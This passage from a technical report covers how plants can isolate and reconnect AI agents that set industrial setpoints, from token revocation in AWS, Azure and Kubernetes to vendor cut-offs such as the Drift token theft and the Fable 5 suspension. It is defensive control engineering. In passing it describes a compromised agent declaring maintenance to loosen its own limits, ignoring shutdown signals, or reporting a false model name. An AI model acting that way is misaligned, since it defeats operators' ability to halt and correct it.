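A second detector helps much more when its errors are unrelated to the first's. If both have the 95% detection and 1% false-alarm rates from the earlier example, an alert from both is real about 90% of the time, which easily justifies isolation at the invented costs. If both use the same temperature sensor, the second may add nothing, leaving the probability at 8.7%. For the heater, the gateway's record of commands and a separately wired temperature sensor would make a better pair. Neither should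 depend on the agent's own account of what it did.

#### Startup and maintenance

Bachmann describes OT traffic as the same devices making the same exchanges at the same pace every day, except during maintenance windows. During maintenance or startup, engineers load programs and move valves in unusual ways, so a detector trained on normal days will raise more false alarms. If the false-alarm rate rises to 10%, only 0.9% of alerts are real. Even that rate justifies advisory mode at the invented costs, and a plant could keep the agent in that mode until conditions return to normal.

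If the agent has to act during startup, it needs a separate set of triggers for that period and a fallback controller tested under the same conditions. The signal that startup or maintenance has begun should come from the PLC or a key switch and expire automatically. Otherwise, a compromised agent could declare maintenance and relax its own limits. More frequent alarms alone should not be a reason to relax the injury limits or the SIS.

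#### Who may act

At Bilfinger, the people who understand the process are responsible for the state of the plant, and Bachmann's team is responsible for the state of the network. They agree in advance which area to isolate, under what conditions and at what cost per hour, then write down the plan and practise it. For an agent, the plan could let an operator remove its write access at any time, and let a security analyst act alone to impose advisory mode, or to isolate the agent where tests have shown that isolation is safe. The plan also has to name someone to make these decisions on the night shift.

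Some triggers may be outside the plant's control. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that the company's monitor can stop a customer's agent conversation, and that it may miss problems or flag legitimate activity. A plant that uses such a service has to treat a stop as a sudden loss of the agent, which can happen while the heater is warming and nobody at the plant has seen an alert.

#### Conditions for reconnection

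Even after the alert has stopped, an agent should not return until staff have found the cause, replaced any exposed credentials and deleted commands still waiting in a queue. The process also has to have been steady under the fallback controller for at least the dwell time that engineers have calculated.

The KTH resets show that removing access is not enough. In Le and Stadler's model, an attacker who loses a computer can start again, and one attacker switched to another route when it could. An agent that restarts with the same instructions, documents and software could likewise repeat its failure. If staff cannot find the cause, they can rebuild the agent from a known good copy and test it on the commands and readings that preceded the incident.

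The agent can then return in stages, first with read-only access and then in advisory mode, while staff compare its recommendations with what the fallback controller does. Both the operator and the security team should approve restoring write access. The agent's first setpoints should stay within a narrower range than before, and the fallback controller should keep tracking the process in case staff have to remove the agent again.

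## Vendor cut-offs: Salesloft Drift in 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in 2026

When a plant rents an AI agent that runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor can cut it off for reasons unrelated to the plant. If the vendor rents the model from another company, that company can too. In 2025, Salesloft and Salesforce disconnected a sales chatbot called Drift after a thief stole its access to customers' data. In 2026, Anthropic withdrew its new AI model Claude Fable 5 three days after launch because of a US government order. Both cases are good evidence of how much warning customers get and which controls they keep, but neither involved plant equipment, so they are not evidence of how a physical process would behave after a cut-off.

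### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. It exchanged data with those companies' other systems, such as Salesforce, a service for storing customer records. A connected app is an outside program that a company has allowed into its Salesforce account.

Once an administrator approves a connected app, Salesforce issues it two strings of characters, an access token and a refresh token, so the app does not need an employee's password. The app sends the access token with each request. This token normally expires fairly soon, but the app can use the longer-lasting refresh token to get new access tokens without further approval. A thief who copies these tokens can usually pose as the app.

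According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the thief got into the company's account on GitHub, a site for storing code, between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports Google's finding that the thief used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to copy data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys. Google's team told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 organisations that might be affected, but none of the companies involved published a confirmed total.

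The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) was one of the victims. The thief explored its Salesforce account for several days, then copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes.

### From revoked tokens to a full shutdown

The companies cut Drift off in stages, which Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) and Salesloft's notices record.

| Date in 2025 | Action | Effect on customers |
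|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's access and refresh tokens | Drift loses Salesforce until an administrator approves it again |
| 28 August, 04:09 UTC | Salesforce disables Drift's connection | Administrators can no longer reconnect Drift |
| 28 August, later | Salesforce disables all other Salesloft apps | Salesloft's main sales platform stops exchanging data with Salesforce |
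| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline | The chatbot disappears from customers' websites |
| 7 September | Salesforce allows Salesloft's apps again, except Drift | Data exchange can resume |
| 16 September | Salesloft brings Drift back | Chat returns, and other integrations follow gradually |

The revocation on 20 August made the stolen tokens useless, but Salesloft asked administrators to reconnect Drift the same day. It had not yet hired the investigators who later traced the theft to GitHub and the cloud environment, so the new tokens went to a system before the theft had been explained. Salesloft saw no sign that the theft continued, but reconnecting so early had the same weakness as the "normal return" setting on a control loop, which lets a suspect agent back in as soon as its connection works.

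Salesforce's second step on 28 August also cut its link to Salesloft's main platform for ten days, although investigators found that the thief had done only limited reconnaissance there. Employees could still make calls and send emails from the platform, but records stopped syncing between it and Salesforce, and automated rules that relied on updates from Salesforce did not run.

Salesloft's other AI agents kept working from the last data they had received. In a sales office, this might produce an outdated summary of a deal. A plant agent that lost its sensor readings but kept its write access could go on sending setpoints based on old temperatures. Staff who isolate an agent should therefore cut its write access before its data feed or at the same time.

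Salesforce used the same measure again in June 2026, when it disabled the connection of an app made by Klue (Salesforce, *Security Advisory*, 2026).

### Who can switch off what

A customer controls its own accounts, connections and permissions. The vendor controls the software that is running, what it remembers, and its internal logs.

| Control | Who holds it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts, connections and permissions in the customer's systems | Customer | Cloudflare disabled Drift's user account and revoked the app's credentials |
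| API keys (password-like strings for programs) that the customer created in other services | Customer | Salesloft told customers to revoke these themselves |
| The app's tokens for all customers at once | Vendor, or the service that issued them | Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens |
| Running process and its memory | Vendor | Salesloft took Drift offline |
| Internal logs | Vendor, or the connected service | Google told customers to ask Salesforce for the thief's queries |
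| Model | Model's developer | Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 |

Disabling a user account may not disconnect an agent. Suppose an engineer connects an agent to the company's Slack messaging account and later leaves, and the IT department deactivates the engineer's account. According to Slack's developer documentation, a bot token belongs to the app, not the person who installed it, so the app can stay installed and keep working. An app that relies entirely on the engineer's own user token stops, according to Slack's developer blog. Staff therefore have to find out which kind of token the agent uses, revoke it, and check that a test request fails. Cloudflare was right to revoke the app's credentials as well as disable its account.

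Staff also have to find every connection. Salesloft at first indicated that the theft affected only customers who had linked Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thief had also used tokens for Drift's email feature to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. A company that had cut only the Salesforce link would have left its email exposed.

Even after the customer has revoked all of the agent's access, the vendor's copy may still be running, with all the data it has collected. The customer can't pause it or inspect its memory. The most valuable control for a plant is therefore the write gateway, because it is on site and can block the agent's commands whatever the vendor does.

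### Claude Fable 5 disappears for nearly 19 days

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

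The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic argued that weaker models could do everything the method revealed. The government's reason was unrelated to how any particular customer's agent was behaving, so customers could not have predicted the cut-off from their own monitoring.

Anthropic announced the suspension publicly but did not say when it would take effect. Willison (2026), a software developer, had read the statement by 9:01 pm Eastern and still had access. He ran a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. The model answered just before 9:58 pm, but at 9:59 pm the script received an error message with instructions to use Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. A customer who read the news that Friday evening had about an hour to prepare, while anyone else could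 have learned of the suspension from the error.

Companies that had built Fable 5 into their products handled its loss differently. GitLab's *Duo* (2026) reports that people who had chosen Fable 5 for the software platform's chat agent got errors and had to pick another model by hand. The workplace software company Notion switched customers' custom agents to Opus 4.8. Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026), a copy of Notion's status notice, lists the incident as lasting 18 days and 19 hours.

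The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on its own services on 1 July. Customers who reached the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited longer. Fable 5 also returned with a stricter filter, which passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. Anthropic acknowledges that the filter blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Some requests from an agent that writes PLC programs could therefore go to a different model, and if the agent runs unattended, nobody may read the notification.

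### When a vendor cuts off a heater's agent

AI models that vendors control are getting closer to operating equipment. Anthropic has offered a first group of laboratories and manufacturers a preview of its Model Hardware Standard, a specification that lets AI agents operate instruments such as robotic arms and liquid handlers.

Suppose a vendor's agent has raised a heater's setpoint to 185 °C for a heavy feed and is due to lower it to 175 °C in ten minutes, when a lighter feed arrives. After four minutes, an analyst at the vendor sees signs of stolen credentials and stops the agent. This is a sound security decision, but the analyst cannot see the heater and does not know about the planned change. The setpoint is still 185 °C when the lighter feed arrives.

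Vendors also cut agents off by accident. On 24 July 2026, at about 13:20 UTC, software began failing to reach Salesforce's marketing service through MCP, a standard for connecting AI agents to tools. Salesforce had removed a shared network route when it retired a related service. It posted its first notice at 17:47, almost four and a half hours after the failures began.

The plant's response must therefore start without waiting for notice from the vendor. The watchdog and fallback controller can do this if the heartbeats stop when the model does. They may not stop, because the software around the model can keep running, as GitLab's service did when it returned errors after Fable 5 was gone. The operator then needs an alarm that lists the agent's latest commands and any unfinished task. This information should come from the gateway's records, because the vendor's logs may be unavailable.

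Next, someone phones the vendor to ask why the agent stopped. An outage, a legal order and a compromised agent can all look the same from the plant. Until the vendor answers, it is safer to assume the agent was compromised and use a setpoint that an operator has approved for the current feed.

### Whether a substitute model is enough

In its error message, Anthropic suggested using another model. Notion switched automatically, which is probably a good solution for drafting documents. Switching would not have helped Drift's customers, who lost their connections rather than the model. In a plant, an automatic switch can also hide the loss of the original model. The heartbeats continue, so the watchdog never acts, and a model that nobody has tested on the heater begins to write setpoints.

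It may not behave like the old one. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, describe an agent as

$$A = (M, \Sigma, P)$$

where $M$ is the model, $\Sigma$ is the agent's stored role, memories and rules, and $P$ is the way it receives its tasks. They replaced $M$ and kept the rest identical. In 5,760 runs with three models, the agent first explained how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. It then had to choose an action in a scenario from a regulated industry, and finally faced a challenge to its choice.

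Every model promised to follow the rules, but some followed them more often than others under pressure. Some swaps changed the agent's behaviour significantly and others did not. The stored role and memories made one model much more compliant and had almost no effect on the other two. The study used multiple-choice decisions and another AI model as judge, so its results cannot be used to predict how a heater's agent would behave. It does show that asking a substitute model whether it will respect the temperature limit is a poor test. Staff need to compare the substitute's actions with the old model's, and run the old model twice to see how much its behaviour varies between runs.

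The agent's history complicates the swap. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, had one model take over from another partway through a series of shopping, travel-planning and web-search tasks. The new model tended to adopt the habits recorded in the old one's history. They measured this as

$$\pi = \frac{v_{\text{inherited}} - v_{\text{own}}}{v_{\text{old}} - v_{\text{own}}}$$

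Here $v$ is how often a model performs a given behavior. Suppose the old model rereads the temperature before 80% of setpoint changes, while the substitute does so before 20% with its own history and 65% with the history inherited from the old model. Then $\pi = 45/60 = 0.75$, so the inherited history moves the substitute three quarters of the way from its own rate to the old model's.

Whether this helps depends on which model is better. The percentages below are the average share of the remaining tasks that the new model completed.

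| Swap | Full history | Summaries only |
|---|---|---|
| Large model to small | 28.6% | 14.7% |
| Small model to large | 23.7% | 29.9% |

Anthropic lists Opus 4.8 among the models less capable than Fable 5. Most of the models tested were far smaller than these two, but if the pattern holds for them, Opus 4.8 would benefit from Fable 5's full history, while Fable 5 might perform worse on its return if it inherited Opus 4.8's history. If the vendor stopped an agent as compromised, however, the agent's history may contain the attacker's instructions, so a substitute should start without that history even if it then performs worse.

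A substitute can shorten the time a plant spends without an agent, provided staff have already tested it on a simulator and in advisory mode. It should not take over in the first minutes, when the fallback controller is safer. The vendor can label each command with the name of the model that produced it, and the gateway can reject commands from any model the plant has not approved. This blocks commands from a model that an honest vendor has swapped in automatically, but a compromised agent could report a false name.

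### Contract terms

The plant's contract with the vendor should distinguish planned cut-offs from emergencies. Salesloft announced in advance that it would take Drift offline on 5 September, and a plant could reasonably demand enough warning to hand over to the fallback controller. A vendor cannot promise this warning when a government order takes effect immediately, and it should not delay a cut-off while a thief is copying data. For emergencies, the contract can require an automatic signal to the plant's gateway when the cut-off happens. The signal should be able to remove the agent's authority but not restore it, so that a forged one causes at most an unnecessary handover. The vendor should also pass on notices from the developer of any model it uses, because the plant may have no contract with that developer.

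Emergency contacts have to reach people who can act immediately. Cloudflare heard about the theft on 23 August, three days after Salesloft had revoked the tokens. Salesloft planned to email Drift's administrators about its restoration. That is fine for a chatbot, but the equivalent person at a plant might be an IT employee who is asleep. The vendor needs the control room's number, and the plant needs a number answered at all hours by someone with the authority to stop the agent and preserve its memory for investigators.

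The contract should set a deadline for the vendor to hand over logs of the agent's commands, the readings they were based on, the model used and any use of the agent's access tokens. Without a deadline, the plant might have to wait its turn among hundreds of affected customers. Cloudflare warns that traffic between two outside companies can be hard to log, so the contract should also name who keeps those logs and for how long.

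The vendor should need the plant's consent to restore service. Before Salesloft's customers could resume exchanging data with Salesforce, Salesloft's staff contacted them to reconcile records that had changed separately during the break. A plant's setpoints, feeds and equipment will likewise have changed while its agent was cut off. The plant can't check the conditions for reconnection by itself, so the vendor should have to supply evidence that they are met and list every change to the model, its filters and its instructions. A plant that had approved Fable 5 in early June would have needed that list in July, because the new filter meant Opus 4.8 could now be answering some of the agent's requests.

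## One furnace agent in a cloud account, a vendor's service and a plant container

A steelworks heats steel slabs in a reheating furnace until they are soft enough to roll. Suppose an AI agent changes the furnace's temperature setpoint every five minutes. The steel now inside needs 1,200 °C, but other steels need other temperatures, so the write gateway accepts any setpoint from 1,100 to 1,250 °C. At 14:00 the agent starts raising the setpoint by 10 °C with each command. The gateway forwards the commands because each one is within the limits. If nobody intervenes, the furnace will waste fuel, the steel will form a thicker layer of scale, and neighbouring slabs may stick together.

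In this example, which uses an invented furnace and AI agent, a monitoring program raises an alert after one minute. Staff take another four minutes to decide to isolate the agent, without yet knowing whether it is faulty or compromised. How long it keeps its access after that depends on whether it runs in the company's own cloud account, in a vendor's service or in a container on a server at the plant. Most of the delays below come from the documentation of Microsoft, AWS (Amazon's cloud service) and Kubernetes (open-source software for running containers).

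In all three versions, the agent's commands reach a message broker, a server at the plant that stores messages until another program collects them. The write gateway collects each command, checks it and passes it to the DCS. Isolation begins at the gateway because it is the only place at the plant that every command must pass through.

### Closing the write gateway

At 14:05 the operator presses a button in the control room, and the gateway does four things.

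1. It closes the agent's session and refuses any further command from it, including one that is already on its way.
2. It moves the commands waiting in the broker to a file that no program can forward. Investigators may need them later.
3. It tells the DCS to cancel any setpoint ramp in progress and hand the furnace to the fallback controller, at the 1,200 °C that an operator approved for this steel.
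4. It reads back the loop's actual mode and setpoint to confirm that the fallback controller has control.

Between the first and third steps, the furnace's local loop keeps working towards the agent's last setpoint, which is harmless here for a few seconds. If the agent had been setting the fuel valve directly, the fallback would need to take over as soon as the gateway closed, with the smooth transfer that engineers use for any change of controller.

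Staff contain the agent's runtime only after the fourth step. Containment can wait a few minutes because the agent can no longer reach the furnace and the operator needs to concentrate on the equipment. If the fallback controller has not taken over, the operator runs the furnace by hand from the DCS. The gateway stays closed, because reopening it would bring back the bad setpoints.

The gateway protects the furnace only if nothing can bypass it. The DCS should accept outside setpoints only from the gateway, and the button must work without the broker, the agent or the internet. The gateway can also fail, so the operator needs a second way to cut the agent off, such as switching the loop to a local setpoint in the DCS. That switch should use the "no return" setting, or the agent could regain control when the gateway recovers.

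Closing the gateway first can warn an attacker, who could then delete logs or move to another system before staff contain the runtime. Staff can keep this risk small by preparing the cloud or container commands in advance and running them as soon as the gateway confirms the handover, perhaps 10 seconds after it closes. Containing the runtime first would leave the furnace exposed for much longer, as the timing calculation below shows.

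### The agent in the company's AWS account

In the AWS version, the agent sends its setpoints to a message queue in the cloud, and a program at the plant copies them to the broker. The agent gets permission to send to the queue from a role, a set of permissions that a program takes on for a limited time. According to AWS, the role's temporary credentials last one hour by default and up to 12 hours if the company allows it.

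Staff don't have to wait for the credentials to expire. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that AWS checks the role's permissions at every request, so a change to the role also affects credentials already issued for that role. The change might take a few minutes to take effect everywhere.

To cut off the agent's cloud access, staff should first attach a policy that denies the role everything, including in new sessions, and then use the "Revoke active sessions" button to revoke the old ones. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, the button blocks anyone who took on the role before it was clicked or within about 30 seconds afterward, but not a program that takes on the role later. With the button alone, an agent that is still running could therefore request new credentials and continue.

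Both measures affect every program that uses the role, so the software that records furnace temperatures will also lose access if it shares the agent's role. AWS can block a single session instead, but the agent could then open another. Giving the agent its own role from the start is simpler. If the message queue has a separate policy that grants the agent access, AWS tells customers to add an explicit denial there. Whoever makes these changes needs permission to edit the role, which few people on a night shift are likely to have.

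Removing the agent's permissions has to come first, because blocking its network traffic or stopping its computing process won't stop a thief who has copied the credentials and is using them from another computer. Blocking traffic is a useful second measure in case someone has missed a permission. Staff should test beforehand whether a new blocking rule also closes connections that are already open. Stopping the process comes last, because it can destroy evidence.

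### Microsoft tokens that outlive a disabled identity

In a second version of the cloud account, the agent runs on Microsoft's Azure and connects directly to the broker at the plant. It identifies itself with an access token from Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. These tokens are valid for one hour by default. The broker can check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting Microsoft, so it could still accept the agent's token after staff disabled the agent's identity at 14:05. Microsoft acknowledges that such tokens may be a security risk when a customer needs to revoke them in less than an hour.

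Microsoft's remedy is continuous access evaluation (CAE). According to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), Entra ID and the services that accept its tokens exchange security events directly, so a service can refuse a token before it expires. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) adds that only some Microsoft 365 services use CAE. For software identities, it covers only requests to Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to Microsoft's own cloud services, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*. CAE does not cover a steelworks' broker, so the agent's last token would keep working there until it expired.

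Even where CAE applies, a revocation can take up to 15 minutes to arrive. Microsoft lets tokens in these sessions last up to 28 hours because it expects events to end them sooner, but one independent test suggests that this does not always happen. *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals*, on michev.info, reports that a deleted software identity could still send requests to Graph for up to 24 hours after Entra ID had issued its token. The identity belonged to Graph Explorer, a Microsoft tool, whereas Microsoft promises CAE protection for a company's own business applications. The result may therefore not apply to a company's agent, but it is a good reason to test revocation before relying on it.

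Azure can also manage the agent's credentials through a managed identity. This spares developers from storing passwords but makes isolation slower. According to Microsoft's *Managed identity best practice recommendations*, Azure caches a managed identity's tokens for around 24 hours, and customers can't force an early refresh. If the broker decides what the agent may do from the groups or roles listed in its token, removing the agent from a group may have no effect for hours. CAE does not cover managed identities either.

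Microsoft recommends giving permissions directly to the managed identity if a company needs changes to take effect quickly. Sumarigo-MSFT (2024), a Microsoft employee answering a question on the company's forum, writes that removing a role assignment can take up to 10 minutes. This helps if the agent's commands pass through an Azure service that looks up the current permissions. If the plant's broker instead relies on the token alone, it needs its own list of blocked identities, which it checks for every message and which staff can edit without going through Microsoft.

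### The agent in a vendor's service

If a vendor runs the agent, the company can close its gateway and disable the identity that the vendor uses, but it can't stop the agent's process. If the agent also holds a one-hour Entra token for the broker, disabling the identity prevents the vendor from getting another token, but the existing one remains valid until it expires. The company depends on the vendor or the service that issued the vendor's own tokens to revoke them, as in the Drift case.

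Some of the company's usual controls also don't cover the vendor's service. For example, Microsoft's Conditional Access policies can restrict an identity to certain network locations, but Microsoft says they don't apply to other companies' cloud services or to applications that serve several customers. A location rule that restricts the company's own software may therefore not cover the furnace agent it rents.

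The company has more control if the vendor's staff or software work inside its AWS account. According to AWS's *Revoke Temporary delegation access*, a customer can end such access before it expires, through either an administrator or the person who first requested it. This would help on a night shift if the person who requested the access is there. Revoking access this way removes access only to the company's account.

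### The agent in a container at the plant

Kubernetes runs containers in groups called Pods, and a program called the kubelet starts and stops the containers on each server. Plant staff can stop a Pod without an internet connection, but several commands that sound as if they would stop it do something else.

The agent can keep running after its Pod is deleted. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, the kubelet first signals the software to shut down, then waits for a grace period, 30 seconds by default, before it kills whatever is still running. This gives programs time to finish their work, but a compromised agent could ignore the signal and use the time to send more setpoints. Developers can choose a longer grace period, so staff need to check the length of the agent's. If the kubelet restarts during the wait, the full period begins again.

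A forced deletion makes Kubernetes remove the Pod from its list immediately, without waiting for confirmation that the software has stopped. If the server has lost contact with the rest of the system, the agent may still be running on it even though the Pod is no longer listed.

Even if staff successfully delete the furnace agent, Kubernetes may start another within seconds, with the same instructions and credentials. Agents that have to be available all the time usually run under a ReplicaSet, which, according to Kubernetes' *ReplicaSet* page, creates new Pods whenever there are fewer than the required number. Staff should instead set that number to zero. If a deployment tool regularly reapplies a saved configuration, they also have to change the number there, or the tool may restore the agent.

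Staff could also be misled by the Kubernetes command that pauses the rollout of a Deployment, the usual means of managing ReplicaSets. According to Kubernetes, the command only holds back updates, and existing containers continue to run. A furnace agent paused this way would go on sending setpoints. Suspending a Job, which is how Kubernetes runs tasks that have an end, terminates the running Pods after their grace period and holds off new ones until someone resumes the Job (Kubernetes, 2021). Neither command freezes the agent so that staff can examine it and let it continue.

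Staff could also try to cut the container's network access with a rule that Kubernetes calls NetworkPolicy. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* lists several reasons why this could fail without any warning:

- The rule has no effect unless the plant has installed a network plugin that enforces such rules.
- The plugin may need time to apply the rule, and Kubernetes can't show when it has done so.
- The plugin's design determines whether a new rule closes connections that are already open.
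- Rules can only add permissions. If an older rule lets the agent reach the broker, a new rule that allows nothing does not cancel it.

The uncertainty about open connections is serious for the furnace because an agent often keeps one connection to a broker open for days. A new rule might block every other route and leave that connection working. To make sure the agent is cut off, staff should delete its account on the broker, make the broker close the connection, and check that a test message fails.

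### Commands that remain in the broker

Stopping the agent doesn't delete the commands it has already sent. Normally the gateway collects each one within seconds. In this example, engineers have set commands to expire after 10 minutes, so that a short gateway fault doesn't lose a setpoint. A command that the agent sends just before it stops could therefore still change the furnace up to 10 minutes later.

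A safety measure can also create a backlog. Suppose the gateway forwards at most one setpoint every five minutes and queues the rest. At 14:04 the agent sends 12 commands in a burst. If they never expired, the gateway would forward the last one at 14:59, long after staff had stopped the agent. If they expired after 10 minutes, it would forward three at most. Better still, the gateway could refuse commands that arrive too soon instead of queuing them.

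A command's lifetime should start when the first server receives it, according to that server's clock, because a compromised agent could write a later time on its own messages. In the AWS version, the first server is in the cloud, so a command that spends nine minutes in the cloud queue should have only one minute left when it reaches the plant.

Restarting the broker may not empty it, because any messages it stores on disk will still be there. Engineers may also have set it to keep the latest message and send it to any program that connects. This is useful for sensor readings, but with setpoints, the gateway could receive the agent's last bad command again each time the gateway restarts.

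### The time to the last possible write

The time from the first bad command to the last one that could reach the furnace is

$$t_{\text{last}} = t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + \min(r, c) + q$$

Here $r$ is the time that revocation takes to work, $c$ is the remaining life of the agent's credentials when staff act, and $q$ is the life of a queued command. The formula uses the smaller of $r$ and $c$ because both periods start when staff act, and the agent loses access when the shorter one ends. It then adds $q$ because the agent could send a command just before it loses access. The formula assumes that staff have prevented the agent from getting new credentials.

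Detection and decision take 5 minutes in every version. AWS gives no exact figure for "a few minutes", so assume 5. With one-hour credentials and a 10-minute queue,

$$t_{\text{last}} = 1 + 4 + \min(5, 60) + 10 = 20 \text{ minutes}$$

Revocation ends the credentials early, so adding their remaining life to the other delays would give too high a total, 80 minutes. Revocation never takes effect for a Microsoft token at the plant's broker, so $r$ is infinite and the time of the last write depends on the token's remaining life. In the worst case, Entra ID issued the token just before staff acted, and the last write comes at 75 minutes. If half the token's life had already passed, the last write comes at 45 minutes.

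We assume that staff delete the container's broker account while Kubernetes stops the container, and that the broker disconnects the container within the same 30 seconds.

| Runtime | Access ends after decision | Last possible write | Highest setpoint | Last write if the gateway closes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS account | 5 min | 20 min | 1,230 °C | 5 min |
| Azure account, one-hour token | 60 min | 75 min | 1,250 °C | 5 min |
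| Azure account, managed identity | 24 h | 24 h 15 min | 1,250 °C | 5 min |
| Vendor's service, one-hour token | 60 min | 75 min | 1,250 °C | 5 min |
| Plant container | 0.5 min | 15.5 min | 1,220 °C | 5 min |

The setpoints are based on the agent keeping to its five-minute cycle. In the AWS version, it can send three commands before it loses access. With a one-hour token, it reaches the gateway's upper limit after five commands and stays there.

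Closing the gateway first brings all the versions within a few seconds of each other, because closing it works regardless of the credentials and the queue. At most two bad commands get through, and the setpoint then returns to 1,200 °C. The container loses most of its apparent advantage, since two thirds of its 15.5 minutes came from the queue at the plant, not the runtime.

The calculation covers only the furnace. After the gateway closes, someone with the agent's credentials could still read plant data or attack another system while the credentials work, so staff also have to contain the runtime.

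People account for most of the remaining delay. If the plant's triggers allow the gateway to close automatically at the first alert, the last write comes after one minute. A reheating furnace probably doesn't need this, because heavy slabs take a long time to change temperature. The invented reactor in the section on T2 would need it, because it could leave only 3 minutes for the handover.

### Copying the agent before stopping it

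Stopping the agent keeps it from harming the furnace but also erases its memory, which may contain the instruction that made it raise the setpoint. Closing the gateway gives staff time to copy the memory before they stop the agent.

Kubernetes can make such a copy, called a checkpoint, while the container is running. *KEP-2008*, the proposal for the feature, describes using it to investigate a possible attack. The container keeps running with no sign that it was copied, and investigators can run the copy elsewhere. A checkpoint takes longer to make when the container uses more memory. Some container software doesn't support checkpoints and returns an error, so the plant should try making one before an incident.

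According to Kubernetes' *Kubelet Checkpoint API*, the copy typically contains everything in the container's memory, possibly including encryption keys. Staff should store it as carefully as the agent's passwords and replace any credentials it contains. A restored copy continues from the point where Kubernetes made the checkpoint, so it could try to send its next setpoint if it were started on a computer connected to the plant. Investigators need to run it on a separate network with no route to the broker.

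In the company's cloud account, staff can copy the machine's disk and export the request logs before stopping it, but the machine's memory is lost unless they have a tool to capture it first. In a vendor's service, they have to ask the vendor to keep the process and its logs. Wherever the agent runs, the plant's own records are the most dependable evidence of what it tried to do to the furnace. They include the commands the gateway accepted and refused, the messages it moved out of the queue, and the furnace's temperatures. Kubernetes can't fill gaps in these records because its network rules can't log blocked connections.

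If an attacker is using the agent to damage other systems, staff should stop it immediately and accept the loss of evidence.

### The three runtimes compared

| | Company's cloud account | Vendor's service | Plant container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act | Operator at the gateway, cloud administrator on the runtime | Operator at the gateway, company's administrator on the identity, vendor on the process | Operator at the gateway, plant's IT staff on the runtime |
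| Fastest effective cut for the furnace | Closing the gateway, in seconds | Closing the gateway, in seconds | Closing the gateway, in seconds |
| Fastest cut at the runtime | AWS: deny the role everything, a few minutes. Microsoft: block the identity at the broker | Vendor stops the agent, in a time that depends on the contract | Set the number of copies to zero, 30 seconds by default |
| What may continue | Copied credentials, new sessions, commands in the cloud queue and the broker | Vendor's copy of the agent, its unexpired token, commands in the broker | A replacement Pod, an open connection, commands in the broker |
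| Evidence at risk | Memory and temporary files | Memory and internal logs, which the company may never see | Memory and files inside the container, unless staff make a checkpoint |
| If the plant's internet link fails | Agent loses contact, and its waiting commands may arrive when the link returns | Same, and the plant can't tell an outage from a cut-off | Agent keeps running if its model is also at the plant |

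The last row matters for staff who might unplug the internet in an emergency. Unplugging it cuts off a cloud or vendor agent, except for commands already in the broker, but can also disable other equipment that needs the link. Plant staff also couldn't use the cloud provider's website to remove the agent's permissions, so they would need someone at another site to do it. An agent in a local container would keep controlling the furnace. If the company's security team works from another city, it couldn't reach the container, and someone at the plant would have to act.

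A container can also depend on the internet if its software runs locally but its model runs in the cloud. When the link fails, the container loses access to the model but still appears healthy and may keep sending heartbeats.

### When the agent shares equipment with plant control

Hosting the agent at the plant lets staff stop it without relying on the internet link, the cloud identity service or the vendor. Krans and Idzikowski write that local hosting reduces delays and keeps sensitive data within the plant's security boundary, although it can cost more and be more complex to run.

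The disadvantage is that the agent runs closer to the equipment meant to contain it. Suppose the agent, the broker and the write gateway share one server to save money. If a fault makes the agent use up the server's memory or disk space, the gateway may stop responding just as staff try to close it. Switching off the server would stop the agent, but it would also stop the gateway and might cut off the operators' view of the furnace. If Kubernetes manages several servers, it may then start a replacement agent on another one.

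A container also shares its server's operating system with everything else running there. An attacker who breaks out of the container could reach the gateway and reopen it. Kubernetes' network rules offer little protection, because they always allow traffic between a Pod and the server it runs on. With most network plugins, they also don't apply to Pods that use the server's own network address.

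On a shared network, heavy traffic from the agent might also disturb the furnace without any valid command, as heavy traffic did to the two pump controllers at Browns Ferry. The agent should therefore be on a separate network segment, with the gateway as its only route to the controllers.

The plant can avoid most of these problems by putting the gateway on its own small computer with its own power supply, and by limiting how much memory and processor time the agent's container can use. The plant can test this setup by switching off the agent's server during a planned stop. If the gateway, the fallback controller and the operators' screens all keep working, nothing the furnace needs is on that server. The test should last long enough for Kubernetes to try to restart the agent elsewhere.

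### Reconnecting in stages

Suppose investigators find that the agent had been reading an outdated production schedule and was heating the furnace for steel that had already left it. They correct the schedule and add a check on its date. The plant still can't simply reverse the steps it took to isolate the agent.

Old credentials are the first obstacle. If the broker unblocks the agent's old identity, any unexpired token will work again, including a stolen copy. Giving the agent a new identity avoids this, because the broker can keep the old one blocked permanently. In AWS, staff can remove the policy that denied the role all access but keep the rule that the revocation button added. That rule blocks only sessions from before the incident, so new ones will work.

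The container needs a different order of steps because Kubernetes can start a Pod before the network plugin has applied the rules for it, which would leave the agent unprotected for a time. Staff should create the rules first and test them with a harmless Pod. They can then start the agent from a known good copy, not from the checkpoint. They should also check that no old commands remain in the cloud queue or the broker, and have the gateway open a session with a new number.

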